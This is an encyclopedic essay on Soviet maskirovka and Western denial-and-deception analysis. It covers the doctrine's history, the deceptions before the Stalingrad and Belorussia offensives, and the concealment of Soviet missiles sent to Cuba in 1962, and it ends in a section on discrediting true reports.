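# Soviet maskirovka and the study of strategic denial and deception

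## What maskirovka and "denial and deception" mean

Maskirovka (маскировка) is the Soviet and Russian military term for every measure that hides forces and plans from an enemy or misleads him about them. It includes both a net over a gun and a diplomat's false assurance. Red Army writers developed the idea into a doctrine in the 1920s, Soviet commanders applied it on a very large scale against Germany and Japan, and Russian theorists still write about it. Western intelligence services study the same conduct, whoever practises it, under the name "denial and deception". The subject matters to anyone who must judge from a distance what another party has and intends. Those people were once mostly general staffs and arms-control inspectors, but they now include people who ask how governments could verify a limit on large computing projects.

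*Maskirovka* comes from a Russian verb meaning to mask or disguise. *A Little Masquerade*, a monograph from the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, gives its title as the literal translation, but this is doubtful because the ending -ka only turns the verb into a noun, much as "-ing" does in "masking". The usual English equivalent is "camouflage", which US Air Force translators used in their versions of two Soviet textbooks from 1975 and 1976. As a result, *Camouflage* (Matsulenko, Beketov and colleagues, 1989) appears to define camouflage as both concealing troops from reconnaissance and deceiving the enemy about their disposition, strength, composition, operations and intentions. This is broader than the usual English sense, since nets and paint can hide a tank but do little to mislead anyone about intentions. The book's examples of "camouflage" include Marshal Vasilevskiy's journey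 to the Far East in 1945 as "Colonel General Vasilev", wearing that rank's insignia.

"Deception" fits maskirovka only a little better. Armstrong (1988), in *Soviet Operational Deception*, uses it for convenience but warns that maskirovka also includes camouflage, concealment, cover, misinformation and the security of one's own operations. In the First World War, the Russian word was narrower than the new French word *camouflage*. Zherdeva (2025), in *Константин Коровин, импрессионизм и камуфляж на Русском фронте Великой войны*, a study of the painter Konstantin Korovin's work for the Russian army, explains that maskirovka had meant hiding, while *camouflage* meant fooling the eye about what it saw. From 1915, the French army had a camouflage section whose artists built observation posts that looked like trees.

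The Russians did not invent these techniques, so there is reason for some caution about Beaumont's judgment in *Maskirovka* (1982) that Soviet ability in this field was unique and "beyond Western military norms". The Soviets do seem distinctive in how thoroughly they wrote the whole range of techniques into their regulations, as a duty of every commander.

### The methods

According to Pirnie (1985), in *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II*, the Red Army's 1939 regulations listed four methods: concealment, simulation (called imitation in many texts), demonstrations or feints, and misinformation, now more often called disinformation. These methods are easier to understand with the concept of a signature, meaning the observable traces by which someone can recognise an object or activity. Soviet manuals call these traces "telltale signs", and Matsulenko and colleagues list many of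 them, including the spacing of positions, tracks and shadows, engine noise, heat, and the flow of radio messages.

Concealment removes or covers a signature. Before the counterattack at Moscow in December 1941, the arriving Soviet troops moved only at night, lit no fires and kept their radios silent. On 6 December, with the attack already under way, the German general staff's daily map showed only seven of the ten armies of the Western Front (a Soviet "front" was a group of armies). Concealment was only part of the reason. Pirnie notes that German pilots saw part of the build-up, but their High Command still believed that the Soviets had used up their reserves. A belief that an observer already holds when the evidence arrives is called a preconception.

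Imitation produces a signature with nothing behind it, usually by using a decoy, which is a dummy object or staged activity that the enemy is meant to mistake for the real one. In the summer of 1943, engineers under a Major Gudimov built nine dummy anti-aircraft guns from painted poles and the wheels of wrecked tractors and set them up at the edge of a forest. They deliberately camouflaged the guns badly, since a battery in plain view would have looked odd, and burned powder to imitate firing. German bombers attacked the site six times in one day and dropped 117 bombs, if the Soviet account is right.

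A demonstration uses real troops to mislead the enemy about their purpose. In one case, a rifle platoon had captured a village that the enemy could watch from a height. All afternoon, its commander repeatedly sent soldiers out to the forest under cover of bushes and brought them back along an open ravine. Prisoners later reported that their observers had counted about 200 men in the village by evening.

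Disinformation means giving false statements directly to the other side. In August 1939, General Georgy Zhukov prepared to attack the Japanese at Khalkhin Gol, on the Manchurian border. His forces passed false information by radio and telephone, asked for materials to build bunkers, and handed out a pamphlet on what the Soviet soldier must know in defence. Together these measures created a cover story, an innocent explanation for activity that the other side will see anyway. The story was that the Soviets were digging in, perhaps for the winter. The Japanese command later admitted, in a passage Armstrong quotes, that it had "no prior clue from intelligence at any level" of an offensive on such a scale.

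### Three levels

Soviet authors classify maskirovka by the level of command that conducts it. Smaller formations conduct tactical maskirovka, which consists mostly of concealment. Pirnie sets the upper limit of this level at the division, and Armstrong sets it one step higher, at the corps. Armies and fronts conduct operational maskirovka, which is meant to keep the enemy from learning where, when and in what strength the main blow will fall. The Supreme High Command and the General Staff conduct strategic maskirovka, which protects whole campaigns. Beaumont warns Western readers against reading "strategic" as "nuclear"; the strategic level differs from the operational in scale.

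Maskirovka at the higher levels depends on the lower ones. An army staff may devise an excellent false plan, but a battalion that lights its stoves in the wrong wood can endanger it. Armstrong therefore treats strict tactical discipline as a condition of any operational success.

### The doctrine's texts

The earliest text that gives a feel for the doctrine is *Krasnyi maskirovshchik* ("Red deceiver"), a magazine that the Higher Schools of Military Maskirovka published in February 1923. *A Deception Primer for the Fledgling Red Army* (Glantz, 2016), by the historian and retired US Army colonel David Glantz, describes a copy. It contains drawings of a camouflaged bridge and false gun positions from the previous autumn's manoeuvres, an article on the tasks of a new commission on maskirovka, and comic sketches about two soldiers named Trosha and Prosha. A book reviewer in the magazine concludes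 that "surprise is a function of maskirovka", and the cover carries a slogan that maskirovka is the sword of the Red Army as well as its shield. Glantz finds the contents crude compared with what came later. He attributes the enthusiasm to the weakness of the new state, which had few weapons and many enemies and needed whatever would make its forces more effective.

According to some accounts, the Russian army had a school of deception in 1904 and disbanded it in 1929. The 1904 date is hard to reconcile with the archives that Zherdeva uses. In them, the army's new camouflage work has no institution behind it until the middle of 1916, and an Officers' School of Maskirovka opens in Moscow in September 1917 under the brothers Alexei and Nikolai Suchkov, who invented a method for spraying paint over positions. Painters taught there, and one of the courses was on the laws of painting. Korovin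 does seem to have designed a protective fabric during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, so there was some interest in the subject by then, but this is not evidence of a school. The magazine proves that schools of maskirovka existed in early 1923. It is unclear whether they grew out of the 1917 school, and the 1929 closing date comes from the same accounts as the doubtful 1904 date.

A directive for higher commands followed in 1924. It named four principles for operational maskirovka (activity, naturalness, diversity and continuity) and listed its components as secrecy, imitation, demonstrative actions and disinformation. The principles lasted. Half a century later the 1976 manual has almost the same four under slightly different names, and Matsulenko and colleagues spell out what they ask of an officer:

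- Activity (in the manual, "aggressiveness") means working constantly to plant a false idea and to provoke the enemy into a move that suits one's own side. Soviet theorists later developed this ambition under the name of reflexive control.
- Naturalness ("persuasiveness") means that a decoy has to stand where a real object would stand, and has to behave like one as well as look like one.
- Diversity forbids routine, because an enemy who meets the same trick several times will sooner or later recognise it.
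- Continuity means that the effort never lapses, before the battle, during it or on the march. Late measures can be worse than none.

The Field Regulations of 1929 called for concealment and speed in every operation because surprise stuns an enemy. By the mid-1930s, Glantz reports, the regulations required each operational plan to include a maskirovka plan. The draft regulations of 1939 required superiors of every rank to practise maskirovka without waiting for special instructions, first using terrain and vegetation and then artificial means.

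Practice lagged far behind the regulations. In September 1941, three months into the German invasion, the chief of the General Staff complained in a directive that troops were painting tanks and guns in colours that stood out against the ground, and that commanders rarely tried to mislead the enemy about their intentions. Matsulenko and colleagues, who otherwise praise the Red Army, report this frankly. Armstrong partly attributes the gap to Stalin's purge of the officers who had drafted the regulations. By the time the Field Regulations of 1943 made maskirovka a responsibility of command, the army had begun to follow its own regulations. It did so most famously at Stalingrad and later in Belorussia.

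The *Soviet Military Encyclopedia* of 1978 widened the term again. Matsulenko's 1975 textbook had described strategic maskirovka as secretly preparing a campaign and disorienting the enemy about the armed forces' real intentions. The encyclopedia defined it as a national-level effort to mislead an opponent about political as well as military capabilities and intentions, one that includes political, economic and diplomatic measures. Under this definition, a foreign ministry or a trade delegation can take part, including in peacetime. Soviet assurances about Cuba in 1962 show that the practice predated the encyclopedia.

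### Who planned it

Red Army commanders and their staffs planned maskirovka themselves rather than leaving it to specialists. Pirnie writes that when a task came down from the higher command, the principal staff officers worked out suggestions. The commander listened and then announced his decision, often just a map overlay and a few paragraphs, which the staff turned into a formal plan. Maskirovka was part of the decision, so it entered the plan at the start. At front level, the chief of staff then drafted the maskirovka plan and the front's military council approved it, within the Supreme High Command's overall intent. Few people saw the commander's decision. The chief of engineer troops might be enough to manage simple measures. For elaborate ones, the chief of staff could form a control group under an officer from the operations directorate, with specialists in fields such as communications.

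There are good reasons to tie the false plan closely to the true one. Someone who doesn't know where the real attack will come might stage a false one that draws enemy reserves to the wrong place. A convincing decoy can also bring large enemy forces down on neighbouring units that had no part in it. For this reason, Matsulenko and colleagues tell small units to conceal themselves without waiting for orders, but to attempt simulation and feints only with permission from the commander above them.

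Deception also takes troops, equipment and time that only a commander can commit. The plan of the Primorye group, which faced the Japanese in eastern Manchuria in 1945, survives in enough detail to show what a false offensive required. Twelve trains shuttled back and forth to imitate the arrival of a rifle corps, two tank brigades and an artillery division. Two rifle companies and two camouflage companies were to simulate the assembly areas of seven rifle divisions and more. One communications company with ten radios supplied the radio traffic, and three aircraft flew reconnaissance over sectors where the Soviets wanted the Japanese to expect a breakthrough. Units of two armies spent fifteen days preparing an attack, and the troops didn't know that it was a sham. A Japanese army commander said afterwards that the offensive through the taiga had been "a complete surprise". Pirnie is more reserved,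 writing that the Japanese had long expected an attack and that the Soviets gained "some tactical and operational surprise".

### Denial and deception

Western analysts distinguish between denial and deception. Denial means keeping true information from an observer, and deception means giving him false or misleading information so that he acts on it. Japan used both before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its navy changed its radio call signs twice in the month before the attack, which was denial, and its Foreign Office announced that a large liner would sail to California on 2 December 1941 to evacuate Japanese citizens, which was deception. Maskirovka covers both, and Soviet writers saw no need to draw a sharp line between them.

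In practice, denial and deception depend on each other. A false picture survives only while the observer can't see the true one, and a well-kept secret tends to leave a gap in what the observer knows that makes him curious. The 3rd Guards Tank Army used both in October 1943, when it moved more than 300 tanks and assault guns about 200 kilometres from a bridgehead on the Dnieper south of Kiev to another north of the city. Hiding the march was denial. An empty bridgehead would have given the move away, so the army also used deception, leaving dummy and broken-down tanks in its old positions and keeping up routine radio traffic from its command posts there. It was out of the bridgehead by 28 October. Armstrong compared the German situation maps with the Soviet accounts and found that the German Eighth Army's map for 30 October still showed it there.

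A second difficulty is that an observer usually has more than one source. Late in the war, German intelligence relied mainly on three collection channels, or ways of gathering information: radio intercepts, aerial photographs and agents behind the Soviet lines. The false story had to hold up in every channel that could contradict it. For a deception on the Vistula in December 1944, the Soviets therefore sent fifteen officers to arrange billets for units that did not exist, so that German agents would notice. Pirnie judges that the deception only partly worked, because the Germans could see for themselves that the real bridgehead was the best place to attack from.

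Americans began studying the subject under its own name in about the early 1980s, but the concern was older. In a 1982 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, Beaumont recalls that analysts had considered the possibility of Soviet strategic decoys since the 1950s, when deterrence depended on bombers, and that in the early 1970s some observers noticed Soviet officers writing more about maskirovka. The vocabulary had not yet settled. Beaumont uses "denial and deception" in passing, but gives "camouflage, concealment and deception" as the common label. Pirnie's and Armstrong's studies for the US Army followed within six years. Both rely heavily on histories that Soviet officers had begun to publish in the 1970s, so much of what the West knows about maskirovka is what its practitioners were willing to publish. German maps and estimates are the main check on these accounts.

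The Western distinction between denial and deception is useful to the target, because the two problems call for different remedies. An analyst who suspects denial wants more collection, or a new kind of it. If he suspects deception, more collection through the same channel may only reinforce the false picture, so he has to compare channels and question his own preconceptions. Methods for detecting deception and recovering the truth are called counterdeception.

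## How the Red Army hid its offensives: Stalingrad and Belorussia

From 1942, German intelligence on the Eastern Front faced both denial and deception on a growing scale. The two best-known cases are Operation Uranus, which encircled the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad in November 1942, and Operation Bagration, which destroyed Army Group Center in Belorussia in the summer of 1944. The Soviets worked hard to mislead the Germans before both offensives, and the Germans misjudged both. It is harder to say how far the Soviet effort explains the German errors, because German commanders had mistaken ideas of their own and, by 1944, few aircraft to test them with.

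### Rzhev-Vyazma, summer 1942

Soviet armies started experimenting with deception during the first winter of the war. In January 1942 the 20th Army, attacking northwest of Moscow, opened its bombardment on a secondary sector to draw attention away from the main one. In February it put mock-ups, explosive charges and loudspeakers playing engine noise on its left flank, then attacked from its right. These efforts were small, and Pirnie dates the first real maskirovka operation to July 1942, when two fronts were preparing to attack the Rzhev-Vyazma salient, a bulge in the German line west of Moscow.

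Zhukov, who commanded one of the fronts, staged a false concentration near Yukhnov, about 200 kilometres south of the real one. Special staff sections under a lieutenant colonel and a major ran it with four camouflage companies, three rifle companies and more than 800 mock-ups of tanks, guns, vehicles and field kitchens. Nine real tanks and about 120 real vehicles made tracks like those of a column, and radio operators sent coded messages on behalf of armies that were not there. When German aircraft attacked, the men fired back and lit bottles of fuel to make the pilots think they had hit something.

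The Germans seem to have believed the deception. They bombed the false railhead, left the two working ones alone and moved four divisions, three of them armoured, to the Yukhnov area. The real attack began on 4 August and, according to a popular account by Vannoy, achieved some surprise and gained 25 miles in two days. It then slowed, and the Germans still held the salient in November.

A deception can therefore succeed even if the attack it supports fails. The display at Yukhnov put German divisions in the wrong place for a while, but the attack still didn't break through the German defences. Likewise, the great victories in Uranus and Bagration don't prove that the deceptions before them worked.

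### Uranus, November 1942

In mid-September 1942, Zhukov and Vasilevskiy proposed the plan for Uranus. They would hold Stalingrad with just enough troops to keep the German Sixth Army busy while fresh armies gathered far out on its flanks, where weaker Romanian, Italian and Hungarian forces held the line. The historian Beevor writes in *Stalingrad (Operation Uranus)* that Stalin wanted only the three of them to know for the time being. Later, commanders passed on their orders in person and put nothing in writing.

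Few places in Russia were worse for hiding an army. The main blow was to come from the Serafimovich bridgehead, a strip of land on the south bank of the Don more than a hundred miles west of Stalingrad. The steppe around it is open and almost treeless. Only one main railway served each of the two fronts north of the city, and the Germans were watching both lines. All troops and supplies also had to cross the Don or the Volga.

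The Soviets dealt with these signatures one by one. They covered heavy equipment on railway wagons with tarpaulins, delayed much of the rail movement until the last possible moment, and then ran trains at short intervals, only towards the front. They ordered all civilians within fifteen miles of the Don Front's line to leave by 29 October, partly so that troops could spend the day in the empty villages. At Uryupinsk, camouflage companies made an ammunition depot look like a farming village. Assault units moved at night behind teams of guides, and radio traffic fell sharply. South of the city, more than 160,000 men, 430 tanks and 14,000 vehicles crossed the Volga in batches at night, among ice floes, and had to be camouflaged by dawn.

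Gunners register their artillery by firing trial rounds to find the range of their targets, and heavy registration fire from newly arrived batteries is a good sign that an attack is near. Vannoy describes a Soviet review of the previous year's fighting which recommended that only a limited number of guns should register. For Uranus, roving detachments fired at random times well in advance and gave their results to the batteries that came later.

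The Soviets also created misleading signs for the Germans to find. The air armies hid their working airfields and built false ones, usually on sites they had once used. There they set out dummy aircraft, vehicles and anti-aircraft guns made from brush and tree trunks, along with dummy soldiers, to mislead German photo reconnaissance. Military newspapers printed articles about defensive operations. Part of the Don Front dug field fortifications, which drew attention away from the bridgehead and suggested that the Soviets meant to stay where they were. The Voronezh Front, which had no part in Uranus, collected boats and bridging equipment as if it were about to attack.

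The bridges over the Don are the most quoted detail of the operation, but sources disagree about how many were real. Pirnie writes that the Soviets built 22 bridges into the Serafimovich bridgehead, five of them dummies to draw German fire. Beevor, followed by other accounts, gives five real bridges and 17 dummies. Both versions total 22, so someone probably swapped the figures. Pirnie's version seems a little more likely, because a tank army, a tank corps, two cavalry corps and numerous rifle divisions would have been slow to cross on five bridges, but this is a guess. A pilot who picked a bridge at random would have attacked a dummy about one time in four on Pirnie's figures and three times in four on Beevor's.

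### What the Germans knew before Uranus

Despite these measures, the Germans and Romanians saw parts of the build-up. The Romanian Third Army, which faced the bridgehead, reported its worries on 29 October. Niemeyer, the Sixth Army's chief of intelligence, showed a newly arrived officer a map of Soviet forces gathering to the north and south. German aircraft caught the 1st Tank Corps moving in daylight. On 12 November the air commander Wolfram von Richthofen wrote in his diary that the Russians were resolutely preparing to attack the Romanians, and he wondered only when the attack would come.

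The staffs above them were much less alarmed. On 6 November Foreign Armies East, the branch of the German Army High Command that estimated Soviet strength and plans, expected the main Soviet effort against Army Group Center, hundreds of kilometres to the north. On 12 November, the day of Richthofen's diary entry, it acknowledged that limited operations against the Romanian Third Army were likely. Kurt Zeitzler, the chief of the general staff, maintained that the Russians had no reserves worth mentioning. On the eve of the attack, the German intelligence map showed six to eight Soviet armies around Stalingrad, but there were ten, with about a million men and a thousand tanks.

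The Germans made a serious error in missing two to four of the ten armies, but they did detect most of them. They almost completely failed to see what those armies could do. Foreign Armies East had failed over the summer to notice that the Red Army was forming five new tank armies, and it didn't know that one of them stood opposite the Romanians until a radio intercept pointed to it shortly before the offensive. Friedrich Paulus, who commanded the Sixth Army, and his chief of staff expected quite heavy attacks, but not a drive deep into their rear. Beevor quotes Glantz's judgment that the Soviets' "greatest feat was in masking the scale of the offensive". Glantz thinks the feints in other regions, such as those around Moscow, had little effect on where the Germans put their forces.

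The forecast of an attack on Army Group Center supports him, because deception isn't needed to explain it. That army group had been fighting defensive battles all autumn. Zhukov was also sending newly formed divisions to quiet parts of the line for training under fire, and Beevor thinks this unintentionally confused Reinhard Gehlen, the head of Foreign Armies East. The forecast was also partly right, since the Red Army attacked at Rzhev again on 25 November, although that attack failed like the earlier ones.

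Another weakness unrelated to maskirovka was that the Romanians kept expecting the attack within the next twenty-four hours. Their warnings began to lose force when 7 November, the anniversary of the Revolution, passed without an attack.

### Bagration, June 1944

By the spring of 1944 the Soviets held the initiative and could plan a whole summer's campaign. They decided to attack in sequence from north to south, with the main effort in Belorussia against Army Group Center. The Germans reasonably expected the main effort farther south, because the Soviet tank armies had spent the winter there and an advance into the Balkans would threaten Germany's wavering allies. In the first week of May, Foreign Armies East predicted that the front north of the Pripet Marshes, which included most of Army Group Center's line, would stay quiet. According to *The Collapse of the Center*, a chapter of the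 US Army's history of the war in the East, the Soviets only had to build up the center without disturbing this existing impression too much.

On 3 May the Soviet General Staff ordered two fronts to stage false troop concentrations from 5 to 15 June, one north of Belorussia and one south of it. The Third Baltic Front was to simulate forces south of Pskov, and the Third Ukrainian Front was to simulate eight or nine divisions north of Kishinev, near the Moldavian border.

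The order to the southern front required real anti-aircraft guns to defend the dummy tanks and artillery, and real fighters to patrol above them, because a pilot who flew low over eight supposed divisions and met no fire would have known at once that they were fake. The front also had to check the display by observation and aerial photography. In effect, the General Staff wanted to see what a German photograph would show.

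In Belorussia, the orders were the reverse. A directive of 29 May allowed troops to redeploy only by night marches, except for small groups, which could also move by day in weather too bad for flying. Newly arrived units were to keep their radios silent and avoid civilians, and their pilots were not to fly over German-held territory. Anti-aircraft units were not allowed to fire in mass at a lone reconnaissance aircraft, since heavy fire would have shown the pilot that something below was worth protecting. Front-line troops built fortifications and laid false minefields in the sectors where they were about to attack.

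These rules protected a large build-up. During May and the first three weeks of June, the four fronts facing Army Group Center gained 60 percent in troops, 85 percent in artillery and mortars, and 300 percent in tanks and self-propelled guns. More than 75,000 railway wagons went to them in June before the attack. Pirnie lists seven armies due to move in from elsewhere, but *The Collapse of the Center* counts only three new ones in the line and finds that most of the extra men went to units already there. Reinforcing existing units probably helped to hide the build-up, because an intelligence service that tracks an enemy by identifying his units sees little change when a known division receives more men.

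### What went wrong with the display

To hide the departure of the 5th Guards Tank Army, one of the armies that moved, the Second Ukrainian Front built five false concentration areas for tanks and twelve for artillery, along with seventeen dummy fuel dumps and twelve dummy ammunition dumps. It also made tread marks and broadcast engine noise. The tank army's staff left behind a script of radio messages, some deliberately in poor code, for operators to send once the army had gone.

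The deception only partly worked. Pirnie attributes this to German agents, who reported the mock-ups, so it failed in one intelligence channel. But knowing that these tanks were dummies didn't tell the Germans where the real ones were. The denial succeeded, because the Germans had still not identified the 5th Guards Tank Army at its new position in Belorussia when the offensive began.

The Soviets were less successful in hiding the preparations at the front. The Germans noticed nothing opposite Army Group Center until 30 May, when the Ninth Army reported a build-up north of Rogachev. More signs followed, and three of the group's armies (the Third Panzer, the Fourth and the Ninth) detected preparations for an attack in their own sectors, mostly identifying the places correctly.

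On 2 June, Foreign Armies East dismissed the activity as "apparently a deception". It knew that the Soviets staged false concentrations and mistook this real one for another. At a meeting on 14 June, its chief warned that an attack on Army Group Center was likely, but he expected it to be a preliminary to the big offensive farther south. Zeitzler had announced before the meeting that its subject would not particularly concern Army Group Center. A captured Soviet pilot then confirmed that Zhukov was in command. During the night of 19 June, partisans laid more than 5,000 charges on the roads and railways behind two of the armies. The next day Ernst Busch, the army group's commander, flew to Germany on administrative business.

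The Soviets began attacking on 22 June, staggering the start over three days so that the attacks would look like separate actions. According to Pirnie, the German High Command didn't recognise until 28 June that the Soviets were aiming for Minsk, which lay behind the German front. By then it was almost too late for Army Group Center to escape, and it lost about twenty-five divisions and 350,000 men.

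According to some accounts, the Germans estimated that between 400 and 1,800 tanks faced the army group. The actual number was at least 4,000. The Soviets had about 2.5 million ground troops ready for the offensive, including reserves, while the army group had slightly over 700,000 men.

### The transfer of LVI Panzer Corps

The Germans made their most damaging mistake a month before the attack. On 20 May, Hitler transferred LVI Panzer Corps from Army Group Center to Army Group North Ukraine, its neighbour to the south. Army Group Center gave up 6 percent of its front and lost 88 percent of its tanks, half its tank destroyers and a third of its heavy artillery. Pirnie writes that the corps was its only mobile reserve. That seems too strong, because the corps was holding part of the line and the army group still had three armoured or motorised divisions in reserve when the Soviets attacked,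 though the two army groups in Ukraine had eighteen.

Pirnie blames the false intelligence picture for Hitler's decision. *The Collapse of the Center* says that the picture changed to suit Walter Model, who commanded Army Group North Ukraine and wanted the corps for an attack of his own. He asked Hitler for it on 15 May. Until then, the Germans had thought that the offensive they expected north of the Carpathians might also hit Army Group Center. Over the next few days, Model's headquarters sent reports indicating that it would miss Army Group Center completely. One of Busch's army commanders had warned him what Model was after, but Busch let the corps go without protest.

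### Deception, self-deception and lost reconnaissance

The dummy concentrations probably did little to mislead the Germans, because they were scheduled too late. The Germans decided in the first week of May that the attack would come in the south, moved the panzer corps on 20 May and dismissed the evidence from Belorussia on 2 June. The displays north of Kishinev and south of Pskov were not due to begin until 5 June. They might still have helped to keep the Germans in their error, but there is little evidence that they did. The false army near Kishinev suggested an attack towards Romania and the Balkans, yet by 14 June, when the display was supposed to be at its height, the German High Command was less worried about the Balkans than before. It was watching the sector opposite Lvov, where the Soviets had three real tank armies. These were the most persuasive decoy of the campaign, although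 they were there to attack once Bagration was under way.

*The Collapse of the Center* therefore gives the Germans a large share of the blame. It argues that they compounded the Soviet deception with an "almost hypnotic self-induced delusion" that the offensive would come where they were ready to meet it. Beevor makes a similar case about Uranus. He thinks the Red Army's secrecy and deception plans helped it less than its earlier attacks north of Stalingrad, which had failed so badly that it looked incapable of a large encirclement, and Hitler's refusal to believe that it had reserves. When his chief of staff told him that summer that Soviet factories were building 1,200 tanks a month, Hitler slammed the table and said it was impossible, but in the second half of the year they built over 2,200 a month.

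But self-deception and maskirovka are partly compatible explanations, because the Soviets were trying to reinforce a belief the Germans already held. A failed Allied operation suggests that deception is harder without such a belief. *Second World War Deception* (Bacon, 1998), a study for the US Air Force's staff college, describes Operation Cockade, in which the British and Americans tried in 1943 to make Germany fear an invasion of western Europe that year. The German leadership didn't expect one, and it moved ten divisions out of France during the operation. Cockade was also short of real ships and aircraft, so it isn't a clean test.

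It is unclear how well the Soviets understood the German beliefs they were exploiting. Bacon studied six Allied operations, including those at Stalingrad and in Belorussia, and lists excellent intelligence about the enemy's reaction among the reasons for Allied success. But Pirnie found no evidence that the Soviets had anything like Ultra, the Western Allies' reading of German coded radio messages. They judged their results from reconnaissance, the outcome of battles and captured officers. Pirnie writes that they played to German attitudes "consciously or not".

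The other rival explanation is that German intelligence gathering had weakened. *Operation Bagration*, an article in The National Interest, cites Glantz as saying that in 1944 the Luftwaffe was in decline and the Soviets had become better at catching German agents. By one account, the air force supporting Army Group Center had 40 working fighters on 22 June and too little fuel to keep them flying. These weaknesses probably help explain why the Germans did not notice the Soviet build-up until 30 May, although it had begun around the start of the month.

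A shortage of aerial photographs can't explain why Uranus surprised the Germans, since their airmen found the Soviet concentrations, bombed them and reported them. Nor can it explain the High Command's misjudgment in the last three weeks before Bagration. By then the High Command had reports from three armies and clear evidence that Soviet aircraft were massing in the central region, but it still expected the main attack in the south until 20 June. More photographs would have strengthened the armies' case, but their superiors had already found a way to dismiss the existing evidence.

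Pirnie judges that Soviet deception was "not sophisticated, but it was clever and effective", and that it fooled the Germans more completely before Bagration than before Uranus. Glantz, in *Soviet Military Deception in the Second World War*, concludes that in the last two years of the war the Soviets had mastered surprise at every level and inflicted on the Germans what the Soviets had suffered in June 1941. Both conclusions seem fair as judgments about surprise. For Bagration, there is better evidence that concealment and the threat from the real tank armies misled the Germans than that the dummies did.

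How much the surprise contributed to the victory is a separate question, as it was at Rzhev. Where they first attacked, the Soviets outnumbered the Germans by at least ten to one in armour, artillery and aircraft. The German Ninth Army was also not surprised. On 22 June its commander, Hans Jordan, wrote in its war diary that the force opposite him was preparing the main Soviet offensive of the year, with Belorussia as its object. He thought his army could stop the attack if it was free to manoeuvre, but his orders were to hold every position rigidly. A week later the Soviets had trapped 70,000 German troops in and around Bobruysk.

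## Cover stories and discredited sources: the Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping nuclear missiles and a small army to Cuba, about 145 kilometres from the United States, and tried to hide the cargo from the Americans. The General Staff called the operation Anadyr. The secret had to last only a few months. According to *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (Absher, 2009), Nikita Khrushchev told his deputy Anastas Mikoyan that he would install the missiles in September and October and announce them after the American elections in November. He expected President Kennedy to accept them, as the Soviets had accepted American missiles in Turkey.

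The plan called for 24 medium-range SS-4 missiles and 16 intermediate-range SS-5s, with another 12 SS-4s and 8 SS-5s in reserve. American analysts estimated the SS-4's range at about 2,000 kilometres and the SS-5's at about twice that.

### The plan and the Arctic story

*Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) gives the fullest account of the Soviet measures. Hansen had served in the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and he relies heavily on the memoirs of General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped to plan the operation. The General Staff at first assigned only five officers to it, four generals and a colonel. They used no typists, so a colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal, and the full plan was still handwritten when Khrushchev approved it on 7 July. From May to October nobody sent a message about the deployment, even in code. Officers carried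 the papers by hand, so American stations had no radio traffic from the planners to intercept.

The planners disagreed about whether they could hide the missiles once they were in Cuba. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, flew there in late May as "Engineer Petrov", a member of an agricultural delegation. He and his experts thought they could hide the missiles. Sharaf Rashidov, the politician who headed the delegation, expected the missiles to blend in with the palm trees. Mikoyan thought Biryuzov was a fool. Gribkov wrote that only someone with no military experience could have believed Rashidov's idea, given how much construction each site needed.

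The cover story for the troops was an exercise in the Arctic. Anadyr is the name of a river, a town and a bomber base in the far northeast of Russia. Soldiers were told only that they were going somewhere cold. Missile engineers, who needed to know more, were told they were taking intercontinental missiles to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where the Soviets tested nuclear weapons. Many units received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. Soldiers who believed the story could not give away the real destination, and if they gossiped, they would spread the false one. After reaching Cuba, one general asked Gribkov why his men had brought winter clothing. Gribkov told him to "think like an adult", because tropical kit might have given the operation away.

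### The voyage

At sea, the cover story changed from an exercise to ordinary trade. Captains left port without knowing their destination and opened their orders at a set point in the Atlantic, with a KGB officer present. Each ship carried folders of information on several friendly countries, so that even the people who compiled them would not know which country was the destination. The ships declared less cargo than they carried, gave Odessa as their port of departure when they had loaded elsewhere, and often named Conakry, in Guinea, as their destination.

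The crews boarded up military equipment on deck so that it looked like part of the ship, put metal sheets around crated weapons to defeat infrared photography, and parked tractors and harvesters where passing aircraft would see them. The troops stayed below, under hatches covered with tarpaulins, in temperatures of about 50°C. They came up for air in small groups at night. In the Turkish straits, crews lowered parcels of vodka and caviar to the local pilots instead of having them board to guide the ships, as was normal.

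Some of the cover stories were implausible. Sixty-seven military specialists flew to Cuba in July posing as machine operators, irrigation specialists and agricultural specialists, though they knew nothing about these jobs. Their superiors advised them to learn the basics from the few real operators and specialists travelling with them. A captain whose ship broke down was to tell anyone who offered help that he was exporting cars, although the Soviet Union had few cars and was not known for selling them abroad.

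In Cuba, the Soviets built a cinder-block wall around the unloading area at the port of Mariel, and people living within a mile of the waterfront had to leave their homes. Dockers unloaded weapons at night and anything that looked like farm machinery during the day. The troops wore civilian clothes, and their escorts wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders only in Spanish. But residents of small towns had reason to talk about the convoys, because the missile carriers were so long that they knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes as they passed through.

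### What the Americans noticed in August

The CIA did not believe the cover story that the ships carried only tractors. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review written just after the crisis, records that on 4 August the President's daily intelligence summary reported eleven Soviet ships on their way to Havana and a strong suspicion that they carried arms. Five days later the count was 32 ships, at least half of them probably carrying arms.

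Some of the precautions gave the Soviets away. Analysts saw that security on these voyages was tighter than usual, even for arms shipments. American radio intercepts revealed the false port declarations and understated cargoes. By 29 August the CIA had correctly concluded that the Soviets were chartering Western ships for ordinary goods to keep their own for military cargo. But the DIA still wrote that day that the heavy shipping probably reflected planned increases in trade.

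Also on 29 August, a U-2 high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft photographed at least seven sites for SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba, along with missile boats. After that, nobody could seriously maintain that Soviet aid was agricultural. Absher, then a junior analyst in the CIA's Office of National Estimates, says nobody he knew there had ever thought it was.

The Soviets could now fall back on a better story, that the weapons were defensive, which was true of much of what the Americans had seen. On 4 September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured the President's brother Robert Kennedy that there would be no surface-to-surface missiles or offensive weapons in Cuba. On 11 September the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union had no need to put offensive nuclear weapons there, although the first SS-4s had landed at Mariel on 8 September.

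### How true reports became unbelievable

An operation of this size will leak. The deceiver can try to stop the leaks, but can also try to have the truth reach the opponent through a source the opponent distrusts. The opponent then rejects a correct report because of its source. If a better source later reports the same thing, the opponent may dismiss it as the old rumour.

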